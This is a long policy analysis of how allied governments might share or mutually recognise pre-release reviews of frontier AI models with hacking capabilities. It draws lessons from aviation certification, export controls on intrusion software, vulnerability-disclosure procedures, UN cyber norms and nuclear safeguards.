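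EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it a day later. EASA then refused to rely on the FAA's approval of the repairs. Its engineers reviewed other parts of the flight controls as well as MCAS, and its pilots flew their own tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA cleared it ten weeks later, in January 2021. Their requirements were largely the same, although EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker and temporarily banned one type of precision landing approach. EASA also announced that it would examine American designs more closely in future, but the agreement between the two sides remained in place.

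EASA could stop relying on the FAA because it had engineers, test pilots and the legal power to ground the aircraft in Europe. A country that had always accepted other countries' certificates could have grounded the MAX but not checked the repairs. An ally that relied on American tests of frontier models would be in the same position unless it kept some testers of its own. It would also need to know who had run each test, since CAISI might have taken a result from the developer, as the FAA took much of its evidence from Boeing.

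The separate review took time that AI regulators may not have. The MAX stayed out of service in Europe for more than 22 months, but nobody can take an open-weight model out of use once its weights are public.

### The conditions, applied to frontier models

Countries' recognition of each other's security certificates has depended on published criteria, repeatable tests, peer checks, fairly stable products, and companies that want a single test. Frontier models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

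The criteria have to be public so that a foreign government knows what a certificate means. SOG-IS (1999) required "agreed and publicly available" criteria for recognition. The American threshold is secret, so it fails this condition. The EU's threshold is public, but it is an amount of computation, so there is no test result for another country to accept. Publishing criteria doesn't require publishing attacks. In the EU's certification scheme, the criteria and certification reports are public, but a certifier reporting a flaw to the national authority must leave out how to exploit it.

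A test can be repeated only if the product stays available. Under the European Commission's regulation, a company must keep a specimen of its certified product for at least five years after any withdrawal of the certificate, so a second laboratory can test the same product. AI developers could store the exact version of a model that a government tested, along with its settings and tools. A second institute should then expect a similar, though not identical, success rate. This condition looks achievable if the developer cooperates and the US government does not object.

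Peer checks would be the easiest to copy. British testers could visit CAISI, watch an evaluation, read the logs and ask why the staff chose their prompts. They could use an open-weight model, so nobody would have to reveal an unreleased one. The Network's joint exercises have given institutes practice in working together, but none involved one institute formally inspecting another. Five years between inspections would be far too long for a centre that changes as often as CAISI.

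Frontier models most clearly fail the condition of stability. A Common Criteria certificate normally stays on the official list for five years, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 12 weeks. If allies had started building a common cyber range when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and took as long as the working group took to write its profile for security components, the range would be ready in autumn 2030.

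A government could still accept a test result for one version of a model for a short time, perhaps three months or until the developer changes the safeguards. Even that might be too long, because better tools may let the same model do more in May than an accurate test found in March. Certified smart cards also become less secure as attackers improve, which is one reason their certificates expire, but the cards usually weaken over years.

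Commercial demand for recognition is harder to judge. Companies that sell firewalls wanted one test because several governments each required their own. AI developers would have a similar reason if they faced a queue of reviews. Four consecutive 30-day national reviews would delay a release by about four months, the low end of UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. But most allied reviews are voluntary, so a developer can skip the Canadian test instead of lobbying Canada to accept the British one. Demand would probably grow if several allies made testing compulsory, as the signatories of the Call for Control want. In IT security, governments set separate requirements before they recognized each other's tests. Allies might likewise have to impose duplicate tests on AI developers before developers press for an agreement to remove them.

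### Where the comparison fails

A firewall certificate is evidence that the product resists attack, whereas a cyber test of a frontier model measures how well the model attacks. The firewall's maker wants it to pass, but a model's developer may have reasons to want either a high score or a low one. The errors differ too, because a laboratory that tests a firewall carelessly lets a weak product through, while an institute that tests a model carelessly overlooks its ability to attack.

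Refusing to accept a certificate also protects a government less when the product is a model. Canada can buy a different firewall if it distrusts the certificate for one. But if it distrusts an American finding that a model is safe to release, it cannot avoid the risk, even though it can run its own test and warn its hospitals.

The national-security exception would also be much larger for reviews of AI models. Governments could agree to recognise each other's security certificates because they excluded the most sensitive uses, which still left many ordinary ones, such as office firewalls. In a review of a model's hacking skill, the main finding is itself sensitive. If governments could reject or withhold such findings on national-security grounds, the arrangement might cover little more than paperwork.

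The comparison holds better for the protections around a model. Testing whether its safeguards block forbidden requests measures resistance to attack, although the tests would need frequent updates as people invent new jailbreaks. Protecting the trained parameters from theft is even closer to ordinary IT security, because they sit on servers behind firewalls and access controls of the kind that laboratories already certify. An ally could accept another country's certificate for that equipment without seeing the model or learning the American threshold.

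## What do export controls, cyber norms and nuclear safeguards show?

Companies press governments to recognise foreign security certificates because recognition saves the companies money. They have much less reason to press for limits on who may use a hacking tool or what intelligence agencies may do with one. Governments have still tried to agree on limits for hacking tools, software flaws, cyberattacks and nuclear material, with very uneven results.

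### One control list, many national laws

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Its members include the Five Eyes, Japan, South Korea and almost all EU countries, but also Russia. They set the lists by consensus. Each government then writes them into its own law and decides which exports to license.

The Wassenaar members added hacking tools to their export control lists after a scandal over surveillance sales. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and journalists found that European companies had sold or offered surveillance tools to governments in the Middle East and North Africa. In 2012 the British government told the maker of one tool, FinSpy, that it needed a licence to export the tool outside the EU because it contained encryption that Britain already controlled. In December 2013 the Wassenaar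 members added the category "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a computer's defences and then takes data or makes a program follow an outsider's instructions. They controlled the equipment and programs that command and deliver such software, and the know-how for developing it.

The EU put the new entries into its export law by the end of 2014. The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments raising serious concerns, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters objected that the draft covered legitimate security research. Suppose a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's software and wrote code to prove that an attacker could use it. Explaining the method to the company might have counted as exporting know-how for intrusion software, so the researcher might have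 needed a licence before warning the company.

The United States dropped the draft and spent 2016 and 2017 renegotiating the text with the other members. The revised version exempts know-how exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. It also narrows the entries for equipment and software to "command and control" tools and leaves out ordinary software updates. The Commerce Department did not issue its own rule until October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

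Meanwhile, Italy gave the surveillance company Hacking Team a broad export licence, then withdrew it in 2016 after a leak exposed the company's customers. American companies still had no rule based on the 2013 text. The shared list therefore did not lead allies to adopt the same policy.

The American rule was mild. BIS's press release is titled *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), but in the rule itself the Commerce Department expects minimal impact because the scope is so limited. Companies can export the tools to most destinations without a licence. They generally need one for government users in a long list of countries that the US government distrusts, and for many private users in some of those countries. They also need one if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without the owners' permission.

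The 2021 rule is far more precise than the June 2026 export-control directive, which cut off every foreigner from two Anthropic models. It separates friendly countries from hostile ones and governments from private users, and it does not restrict private foreign users who are already in the United States. American officials therefore had a way to treat a British tester differently from a Chinese intelligence officer years before they wrote to Anthropic.

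The United States was late in carrying out the 2013 agreement because the original text would have burdened its security industry. But it worked for two years to change the text and eventually adopted it, which suggests that it felt some obligation even though it disliked the terms.

Allies who want a common rule for frontier models could avoid much of this trouble by showing a draft to defenders before signing it. A rule covering any model that can write working attack code would also restrict tools that a hospital's security staff need, much as the 2013 text covered researchers' proof-of-concept code. The allies would also have to decide how to treat open-weight models. American export rules do not cover software already published for everyone, so an AI rule with the same exemption would have no effect on a model that anyone can download.

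### Similar reviews of software flaws, separate decisions

Several allied governments already have national procedures for deciding whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it secret for spying. The US procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Frontier-model reviews involve the same conflict of interest.

Harm to an ally helped prompt the United States to publish its procedure. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built an attack tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. The White House published the procedure that November. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases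 Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the decision to publish to criticism over attacks that exploited flaws the government had withheld.

Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, agencies disclose a flaw unless they have "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Short of full disclosure, they can tell some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or inform allied governments at a classified level. The American agencies decide which to do, so allies have no right to a warning.

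Britain published its own procedure in November 2018. IPCO, the office that oversees how British agencies use their surveillance powers, reports in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, always starts from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. To keep a flaw, GCHQ must find a clear and overriding benefit to national security. IPCO's *The Equities Process* acknowledges that flaws can harm allies' systems as well as Britain's.

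SecurityWeek found the American and British principles for disclosing security flaws almost identical, and Australian and Canadian agencies published similar ones soon afterwards. No treaty required these principles, so they are a fairly good example of national reviews producing a shared expectation that governments disclose flaws by default and need a formal reason to keep one secret. The expectation isn't universal. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days.

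Each ally still makes its own decisions and chooses who makes them. The American process includes many agencies, with the NSA as its secretariat. In Britain, the chair of the deciding board usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complains in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that almost all the people who decide seem to come from the intelligence community.

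When allies decide separately whether to disclose a flaw, any one of them can end the secrecy for all. Suppose three allies find the same flaw and each independently has a 70 percent chance of disclosing it. The chance that all three keep it secret is about 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Real allies may consult one another, but an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret still has reason to hope that few others find it. If Britain and Japan tested a new model alongside the United States, they might use it to find the same flaws and report them. An American agency might therefore prefer to test alone for as long as possible.

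It is hard to tell whether agencies disclose flaws when they lose something by doing so. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them had first come up in earlier years, which suggests that agencies had kept them for a while. The office does not know how many of the 39 have been patched.

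US agencies disclosed 39 zero-day vulnerabilities in 2023, but the number they kept is secret. The 39 would be 95 percent of the total if agencies kept 2, and 10 percent if they kept 350. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that loopholes let the government leave some flaws out of the review.

Individual disclosures offer a little more evidence. Lawfare describes how Britain's cyber security centre, part of GCHQ, told Microsoft in 2019 about a major flaw later known as BlueKeep. The fix protected Windows users around the world, presumably including some GCHQ would have liked to spy on.

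Britain has also let an outsider look at its secret decisions. GCHQ invited IPCO to oversee the process in November 2018, and IPCO's staff observed a board meeting the next year. This oversight has had a legal basis since December 2022. By contrast, Andi Wilson of the think tank New America said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that the American charter was "policy not law" and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen".

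An ally that cannot see the American threshold for frontier models could ask Washington for something like the British oversight. Each year, a cleared official outside the NSA could confirm, without revealing the threshold, that the agency had applied it consistently. The ally would still have to trust the official, but this would require less trust than letting the agency judge itself.

AI may overwhelm these procedures. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the American process must change to handle the many flaws AI will discover. Daniel knew that process well as President Obama's cyber coordinator. Claude Mythos Preview alone found thousands of flaws, and a board that considered ten a week would need almost two years to get through the first thousand.

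When more flaws are being found, each secret one also stays useful for less time. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites, that researchers found with an OpenAI model in August 2026. The developers had a fix ready by late October, but attackers had begun trying to use the flaw days earlier.

Disclosure doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. A week after the PHP flaw became public, operators in the United States had patched just over a quarter of their exposed services, and those in Japan about the same share. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that the American clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, now called Gold Eagle, aims to check reports, remove duplicates and speed up repairs. Allies could agree to exchange this kind of information while still deciding separately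 which flaws to keep secret.

### Whether the UN norms restrain anyone

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for how states should act in cyberspace. Russia had first raised the subject at the General Assembly in 1998, so agreement took 17 years. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021.

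Under some of the norms, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, or attack the emergency teams that respond to incidents. Under other norms, states should cooperate, for example by helping a country whose infrastructure is under attack.

At least one of these norms followed existing national practice. Emergency response teams had worked together across borders since around 1990, and the norm protecting them formalized an expectation that professionals already held. The norm on infrastructure had less basis in national practice. Several of the governments that agreed to it were developing ways to attack infrastructure, and few had said publicly what they would refrain from doing.

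One norm bears directly on model reviews. Under it, states should encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws and share information about remedies. An ally could cite it to argue that a government should report the flaws it finds while testing a model. But "encourage" is weak wording, and it is unclear whether the norm requires a state to report what its own spies discover.

Breaches soon followed. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and in June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, causing billions of dollars of damage. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, but Russia denied involvement.

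Governments have become more willing to treat such attacks as rule violations. When the EU condemned hacking from Chinese territory in July 2021, it cited the norms all UN members had endorsed. In September 2022 the United States blamed Iran for an attack on the Albanian government and cited the specific norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. Compliance with the UN norms is poor, but they therefore do reasonably well on a second test, whether others criticise a breach as breaking a rule.

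Sceptics argue that a norm restrains no one if Russia and Iran can accept it and then violate it with few consequences. Defenders of the norm reply that accused governments almost always deny an attack instead of claiming a right to it, and that nobody can count the attacks governments considered and decided against. But the denials are weak evidence, because a government that recognised no norm would also deny an attack to avoid sanctions or protect its methods.

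Some hostile conduct does not break the norms as they are worded. American officials say that Chinese hackers have hidden inside the networks of American utilities to prepare for a possible conflict. China denies this, but even if it admitted the hacking, it could argue that the hackers broke no norm because hiding in a network does not damage it. The norms also don't forbid espionage, even against allies.

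Allies should be able to agree on a more precise text than one that has to satisfy both Russia and the United States. But they would lose one advantage of the UN norms, which is that some breaches are obvious. When an attacker shuts down a power grid, people notice and investigators try to find out who did it. If the British government kept a dangerous test result from Canada, Canadians might never know they should have been warned. An allied norm on sharing results would need a record of who had tested what and whom they had told, so that allies could identify breaches and complain about them.

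### The code on commercial hacking tools

Governments have moved faster on companies that sell hacking tools. The United States put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on an export blacklist in November 2021. In March 2023 it barred its own agencies from using commercial spyware that posed serious security risks or that foreign governments were likely to misuse.

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to discuss the trade in commercial hacking tools with other governments, companies and researchers. In April 2025 more than 20 governments supported a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, states should regulate and oversee their own purchase and use of these tools, and use export controls and their buying power against irresponsible sellers. Israel, where several leading vendors began, did not sign up.

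Governments agreed on the code about three and a half years after the American blacklisting, while the UN norms took much longer. The code was probably easier to agree on because it criticises private sellers but lets governments keep buying. There is still little evidence of what a signatory would do if the code required it to refuse a licence to one of its own profitable companies.

AI will make the code harder to apply. Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* notes that spyware vendors topped Google's 2025 list of groups exploiting previously unknown flaws, ahead of states such as China. AI lowers the cost of finding these flaws, so more companies can enter the market, and those under sanctions need less revenue to cover their costs.

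The useful part of the code for frontier-model reviews is that it treats governments as users who need supervision. A government that receives a model with its safeguards off has a powerful hacking tool, even if it asked for the model only to test it. The signatories have already accepted that agencies buying spyware need rules and oversight. They could extend this principle to models that agencies receive for testing, for instance by requiring a record of every use outside the test.

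### What nuclear inspectors can count

People who want stronger international controls on AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. These inspections also grew out of national practice. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to friendly countries on condition that American inspectors could visit. It later handed much of the inspection work to the IAEA, founded in 1957.

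The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections of their nuclear material. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export guidelines in 1978.

Much of an inspector's work resembles accounting. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a state to make a bomb. If a store held 100 kilograms in January and shipped out 20, it should hold 80 in June. Inspectors who measured only 71 would know that more than a bomb's worth was missing. Between visits they can rely on seals and cameras.

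States accepted nuclear inspections partly because suppliers would otherwise refuse them fuel and technology. They also wanted assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and American protection gave some allies less reason to build their own. Even so, Western European countries did not want the IAEA to replace their existing joint inspectorate, Euratom. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's work but also makes independent checks.

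States have a mixed record of following nuclear rules when doing so went against their interests. After accepting stricter inspection rules, South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled international inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The suppliers have also made exceptions. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from their rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear facilities under inspection.

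Inspectors can also miss what a state never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. IAEA members responded in 1997 with a stronger, optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work. A voluntary review of AI models has the same gap, because it covers only the models that developers choose to submit.

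Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that computing chips could serve the same role in AI oversight as nuclear material does in nuclear safeguards. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre that is hard to hide, and many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore make access to chips depend on accepting oversight, as suppliers did with nuclear fuel.

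The argument is strong for detecting large training runs but weaker for judging what a model can do. Belfield acknowledges that regulating by capability would be more direct, but points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. He also assumes that more computing will continue to drive progress, and concedes that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for giant data centres.

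Cyber capabilities weaken the analogy with nuclear safeguards further. An inspector who counts chips learns roughly how large a model someone could train, but not whether it can break into a bank's network. Only testing the model can show that, and the result may become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The amount of plutonium in a sealed container stays practically the same between inspections, but a model can become a better attacker when its users get better tools.

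Model theft is also harder to notice. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium reduces the stock by that amount, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft just by checking that the file is still there. Governments can at least verify that they have tested the same version by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the model's files that change if anyone alters them. Two institutes with matching hashes have the same parameters, though they may still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

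Mengesha finds other obstacles. AI harms often lack clear boundaries; for example, a cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety systems. Governments also don't have the decades that older regimes took to build trust. However, some practices from those regimes don't depend on counting anything. The IAEA's standard scale for nuclear incidents lets governments understand each other's reports in an emergency without arguing about terms, and international health rules require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The Paris signatories, who recognised the value of a common way to classify AI incidents, could borrow both the standard scale and the reporting deadline.

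The nuclear bargain places the heaviest duties on countries that receive the technology, while the five nuclear powers open facilities to inspection only by choice. An AI scheme on the same terms might let Washington inspect how Britain or Japan protects an American model, without giving either country the right to test the next one. Some allies might accept these terms in return for early access, but they would be a condition of supply more than a shared norm.

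### The cases compared

| Case | National practice that came first | What became common | How long it took | Followed when costly? | Implication for AI review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion-software controls | British licensing of one surveillance tool | A control list, but not licensing decisions | About a year to agree, then nearly eight for the US rule | Late, and after the US renegotiated the text | Let defenders test a rule before governments sign it |
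| Flaw disclosure | Secret American and British procedures | Disclosure by default, without joint decisions | A year between the US and British publications | Some disclosures, but the number of flaws kept is secret | Add independent oversight that allies can trust |
| UN cyber norms | Cooperation between emergency teams; little on infrastructure | Eleven voluntary norms | 17 years | Often broken, though victims now cite them | Record test results and warnings so that breaches are visible |
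| Pall Mall code | American blacklisting and limits on official use | Voluntary rules for buying and selling hacking tools | About three and a half years | Too early to tell | Supervise governments that receive unrestricted models |
| Nuclear safeguards | American inspections as a condition of supply | Inspection of material and common export rules | About 15 years, with a major revision in 1997 | Usually, with serious violations and an exemption for India | Count chips and verify versions, but test capability separately |

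The durations in the table depend on the starting dates chosen. The nuclear figure runs from the American supply agreements of the mid-1950s to the treaty's entry into force, and would be about ten years longer if it began with the first failed proposals for international control in 1946. The UN figure starts with a Russian resolution that proposed no norms. A difference of a few years is not important here, but all these arrangements took longer than the 12 weeks between Mythos 5 and its successor.

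### Were the analogies chosen to fit?

People can choose the precedent that supports what they already believe, such as nuclear safeguards if they favour inspections or the UN cyber norms if they think agreements are useless. A table that includes both has the same problem, because someone still chose which precedents to include.

Replacing one row of the table can change the impression it gives a great deal. Biological weapons are as natural a comparison as nuclear ones, because a small sample of a pathogen, like a single copy of a model, can be multiplied. The convention that banned them took effect in 1975 but has no inspection body, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to create inspections. Including American export controls on encryption would also make the table less encouraging. Washington restricted strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up most of those limits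 by 2000, partly because foreign companies were selling similar products and programmers were sharing the code online.

It helps to compare particular features instead of whole regimes. Belfield, for example, gives reasons for likening chips to nuclear material and states which developments would undermine those reasons. A downloadable model resembles published encryption software more than plutonium, because nobody can recall the copies. An unreleased model on a developer's servers is closer to the nuclear case, because the developer controls access and can demand something in return for it. A government may therefore need different precedents for the same model before and after its release.

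There are also too few historical cases, and they are too closely connected, to estimate the odds for AI. The same handful of governments shaped most of them, and failed proposals tend to leave fewer records than regimes that survived. Still, governments agreed on definitions, export lists and even inspections of other countries, while the most powerful among them kept control over their own secret capabilities. That pattern holds even if biological weapons and encryption replace two of the cases. None of the cases is a precedent for an allied agreement that would require the NSA to give up a software flaw because a British test had found it.

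## Which arrangements could turn separate reviews into common rules?

In the older regimes, powerful governments accepted common rules as long as they kept control of their own secrets. Five possible arrangements for frontier models would require more of them, to varying degrees. Testing institutes could accept one another's results, or the United States could admit allies to its own review. Middle powers, meaning sizeable economies that trail the United States and China in AI, could bar untested models from their markets. The United States could lead a joint project with allies and companies, or states could create an international institution.

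Several of these designs exist only as a few lines in an essay or a remark by an official. The same questions apply to all of them: what the United States must give up, what allies without frontier developers contribute, whether the design can work with a classified threshold, whether it covers open-weight models and developers that refuse to take part, and what happens when a member breaks the rule.

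### Accepting one another's tests

The German Marshall Fund comes closest to proposing mutual recognition. It suggests tying a transatlantic working group on frontier AI to the mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity that the United States and the EU have committed to pursue as part of their trade framework. The group would let governments settle disputes over export controls before those disputes do more damage. Britain and the United States took an earlier step in 2024, when their AI safety institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*.

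The best argument for this design is that it requires little, since the institutes already exist and can begin with open-weight models. Recognition could also give their findings some legal weight. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) points out that liability cases often depend on expert analyses and industry standards, even when these are not binding. If several institutes published the same finding that a model's dangers far outweighed its uses, a developer that released the model anyway would risk ruinous lawsuits. But a Canadian court could not use an American finding that remained classified.

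Recognition would let governments accept each other's test findings, but each would still decide how to respond to them. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. The AI Office might accept a CAISI result as evidence, but the developer would still have to meet its duties under the AI Act. Recognition also would not give anyone access to an unreleased model.

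### An allied tier in the American review

The June executive order gives "trusted partners" early access to models but sets no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether the unpublished framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments. If it doesn't, American agencies could probably admit allied institutes as trusted partners without a new law or treaty.

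Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates who is responsible for science and technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Lori Trahan's proposal to give Australia priority access would have a similar effect for one ally.

An allied tier would need a fixed delay, such as seven days, because an institute cannot plan around an open-ended one. A seven-day rule would still give Washington a week's head start to protect its own networks, which was the stated reason for the September request. But Washington could no longer decide how long its allies wait for each model.

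This design suits a classified threshold better than most because Washington would only have to tell its allies that a model had qualified. They could then run their own tests without knowing the American benchmark or the score.

The tier would cover only models that developers chose to submit, so it would miss open-weight models and any company that refused. It would also favor Washington, which could expel an ally the same day the ally leaked a model, while an ally could only complain if Washington missed its own deadline. The ally could at least cite a specific rule, which Britain could not do in September.

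Membership would be contentious too. Zelikow and colleagues warn against automatically choosing the Five Eyes, which grew out of cooperation on signals intelligence in the Second World War. They would start with the American and British institutes and expand from there.

### Common requirements backed by market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to set their own conditions for market access. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their essay, which names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. These countries would open their combined markets only to models that had been tested before deployment and independently audited. They would also share test facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on a common agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

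This design doesn't require the United States to sign on. A developer that wants customers in Tokyo, Delhi and Berlin would have to submit its model whether or not the White House approved of the rule. The coalition would set its own public threshold, so the secrecy of the American one would matter little. A country with no testers could still contribute access to its customers and enforcement through its courts. The same laws could cover companies that host open-weight models.

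Getting the countries to pass similar laws would be hard. The EU already has fines, while Japan's AI law has no penalties. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the original signatories of the Call for Control, even though signing it is a much smaller commitment than closing a market. Members would also be tempted to cheat. If South Korea let in an untested model while the others waited, Korean companies would get it first. The others could shut South Korea out of their test facilities, but they would be very unlikely to stop buying its chips.

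### A US-led partnership with companies

Zelikow and colleagues note that governments cannot match private companies' money, staff and knowledge. They propose that companies do most of the work to find out what hostile users could do with the most advanced models and to develop defences, under the direction of the United States and a few allies. A wider group would include the countries that supply chips and other hardware. Belfield goes further, proposing that allied governments and companies train frontier models together at heavily secured sites, beginning with a pilot project. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by a single company or state.

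Some developers have asked for an American-led coalition, though not a joint project. The German Marshall Fund reports that at the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for binding rules on model access and chip exports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

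Allies would gain a part in the work instead of waiting for a finished model. Cleared staff from several countries could also share a classified threshold. In return, the allies would contribute researchers and things the United States cannot easily replace, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Korean memory chips. Zelikow and colleagues note that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe their work protects more than one country.

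But this design would require the United States to share control of some of its most sensitive work, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* finds that the administration's international AI policy has focused mainly on exports. Even the programme for foreign AI companies aims to integrate them with American technology. American arms-export rules would also be an obstacle.

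The US president could compel American developers to take part under the Defense Production Act, although Zelikow and colleagues advise against relying on coercion. Chinese developers would stay outside the arrangement, so the partners could only test their open-weight models and prepare defences. Cooperation would not guarantee lasting access. Britain and the United States worked closely on nuclear weapons during the Second World War, then fell out over sharing them and later repaired the relationship.

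### An institution that convenes states

The signatories of the Call for Control asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a threshold. Belfield's proposed institution would grow out of the Network's testing work and later monitor whether countries regulate their developers properly. Countries that didn't would lose the right to import advanced chips. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar bargain, "Chips for Peace", in which members would also share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out.

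The strongest reason for a global institution is the need to include China. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* argues that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers don't apply to them. The other four designs give China little reason to cooperate. The United States and China have at least agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

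The United States has rejected anything much stronger. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that his government opposed centralised international control of AI. Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Zelikow and colleagues also thought it was too early to copy nuclear institutions, since the leading countries had not yet settled their own principles. They pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement.

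An institution that only convened states would be easier to create, but it would need a public trigger, because most members could not see a classified threshold. Developers' own announcements might serve as that trigger. OpenAI's August warning about Astra, for example, came less than a month before the company began releasing the model. States could have met in between to ask who would test it and which systems needed protection. They could not have delayed the release, and a developer could avoid such a meeting by making no announcement.

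### The same questions for all five

| Design | What the United States gives up | What allies without frontier developers bring | Can it work with a classified threshold? | Does it reach unwilling developers and open-weight models? | What if a member breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Little beyond sharing methods and some results | Testers, and checks on other institutes | Only for tests outside the classified benchmark | Open-weight models, after release | Others stop accepting its results |
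| Allied tier | Control over how long allies wait | More testers, and repairs to foreign software | Yes, if Washington announces which models qualify | No | Washington can expel an ally; an ally can complain |
| Market-access coalition | Nothing by agreement, but its developers face new duties | Customers and legal powers | It would set its own public threshold | Developers that want to sell there, and companies that host open models | Others can deny it shared facilities |
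| US-led partnership | Sole control of some sensitive work | Chips, equipment and researchers | Yes, among cleared staff | American developers if the president compels them; open models only through testing | Partners can withhold technology, at a high cost to both sides |
| International institution | Some freedom to decide alone | Political support and local expertise | No, it needs a public trigger | Only if their governments join | A meeting, and in some versions a loss of chip imports |

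None of the designs can stop people from downloading an open-weight model, and even Washington's toughest measures target something else. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* describes how the government responded to Kimi K3 with trade and sanctions tools. By its own account, the misconduct involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not the published weights.

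Mutual recognition and an allied tier would work better together than either would alone, because mutual recognition supplies a common method and an allied tier supplies a model to test.

### An illustration: an allied review in 30 days

In this invented example, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have adopted both designs, at first without an American head start. A Californian developer has just finished a model with strong hacking skills. No government has proposed this timetable.

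| Days | Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer notifies all four governments and gives them the model's version and release date | **Political veto:** the White House asks the developer to tell only American agencies |
| 1–3 | The institutes divide the tests, and two of them agree to run the same cyber range | **Secrecy:** American officials won't say what their benchmark covers |
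| 4–15 | The institutes test the model on the developer's servers | A shortage of staff or copies of the range |
| 16–20 | They compare results and write a shared summary | **Disagreement** over the results; **secrecy** if an agency wants to keep a flaw |
| 21–29 | Software makers prepare fixes, and hospitals, banks and power companies install them | **Secrecy**, if nobody may warn the makers; slow repairs |
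| 30 | The developer releases the model with safeguards | **Political veto:** a government orders the developer to stop |

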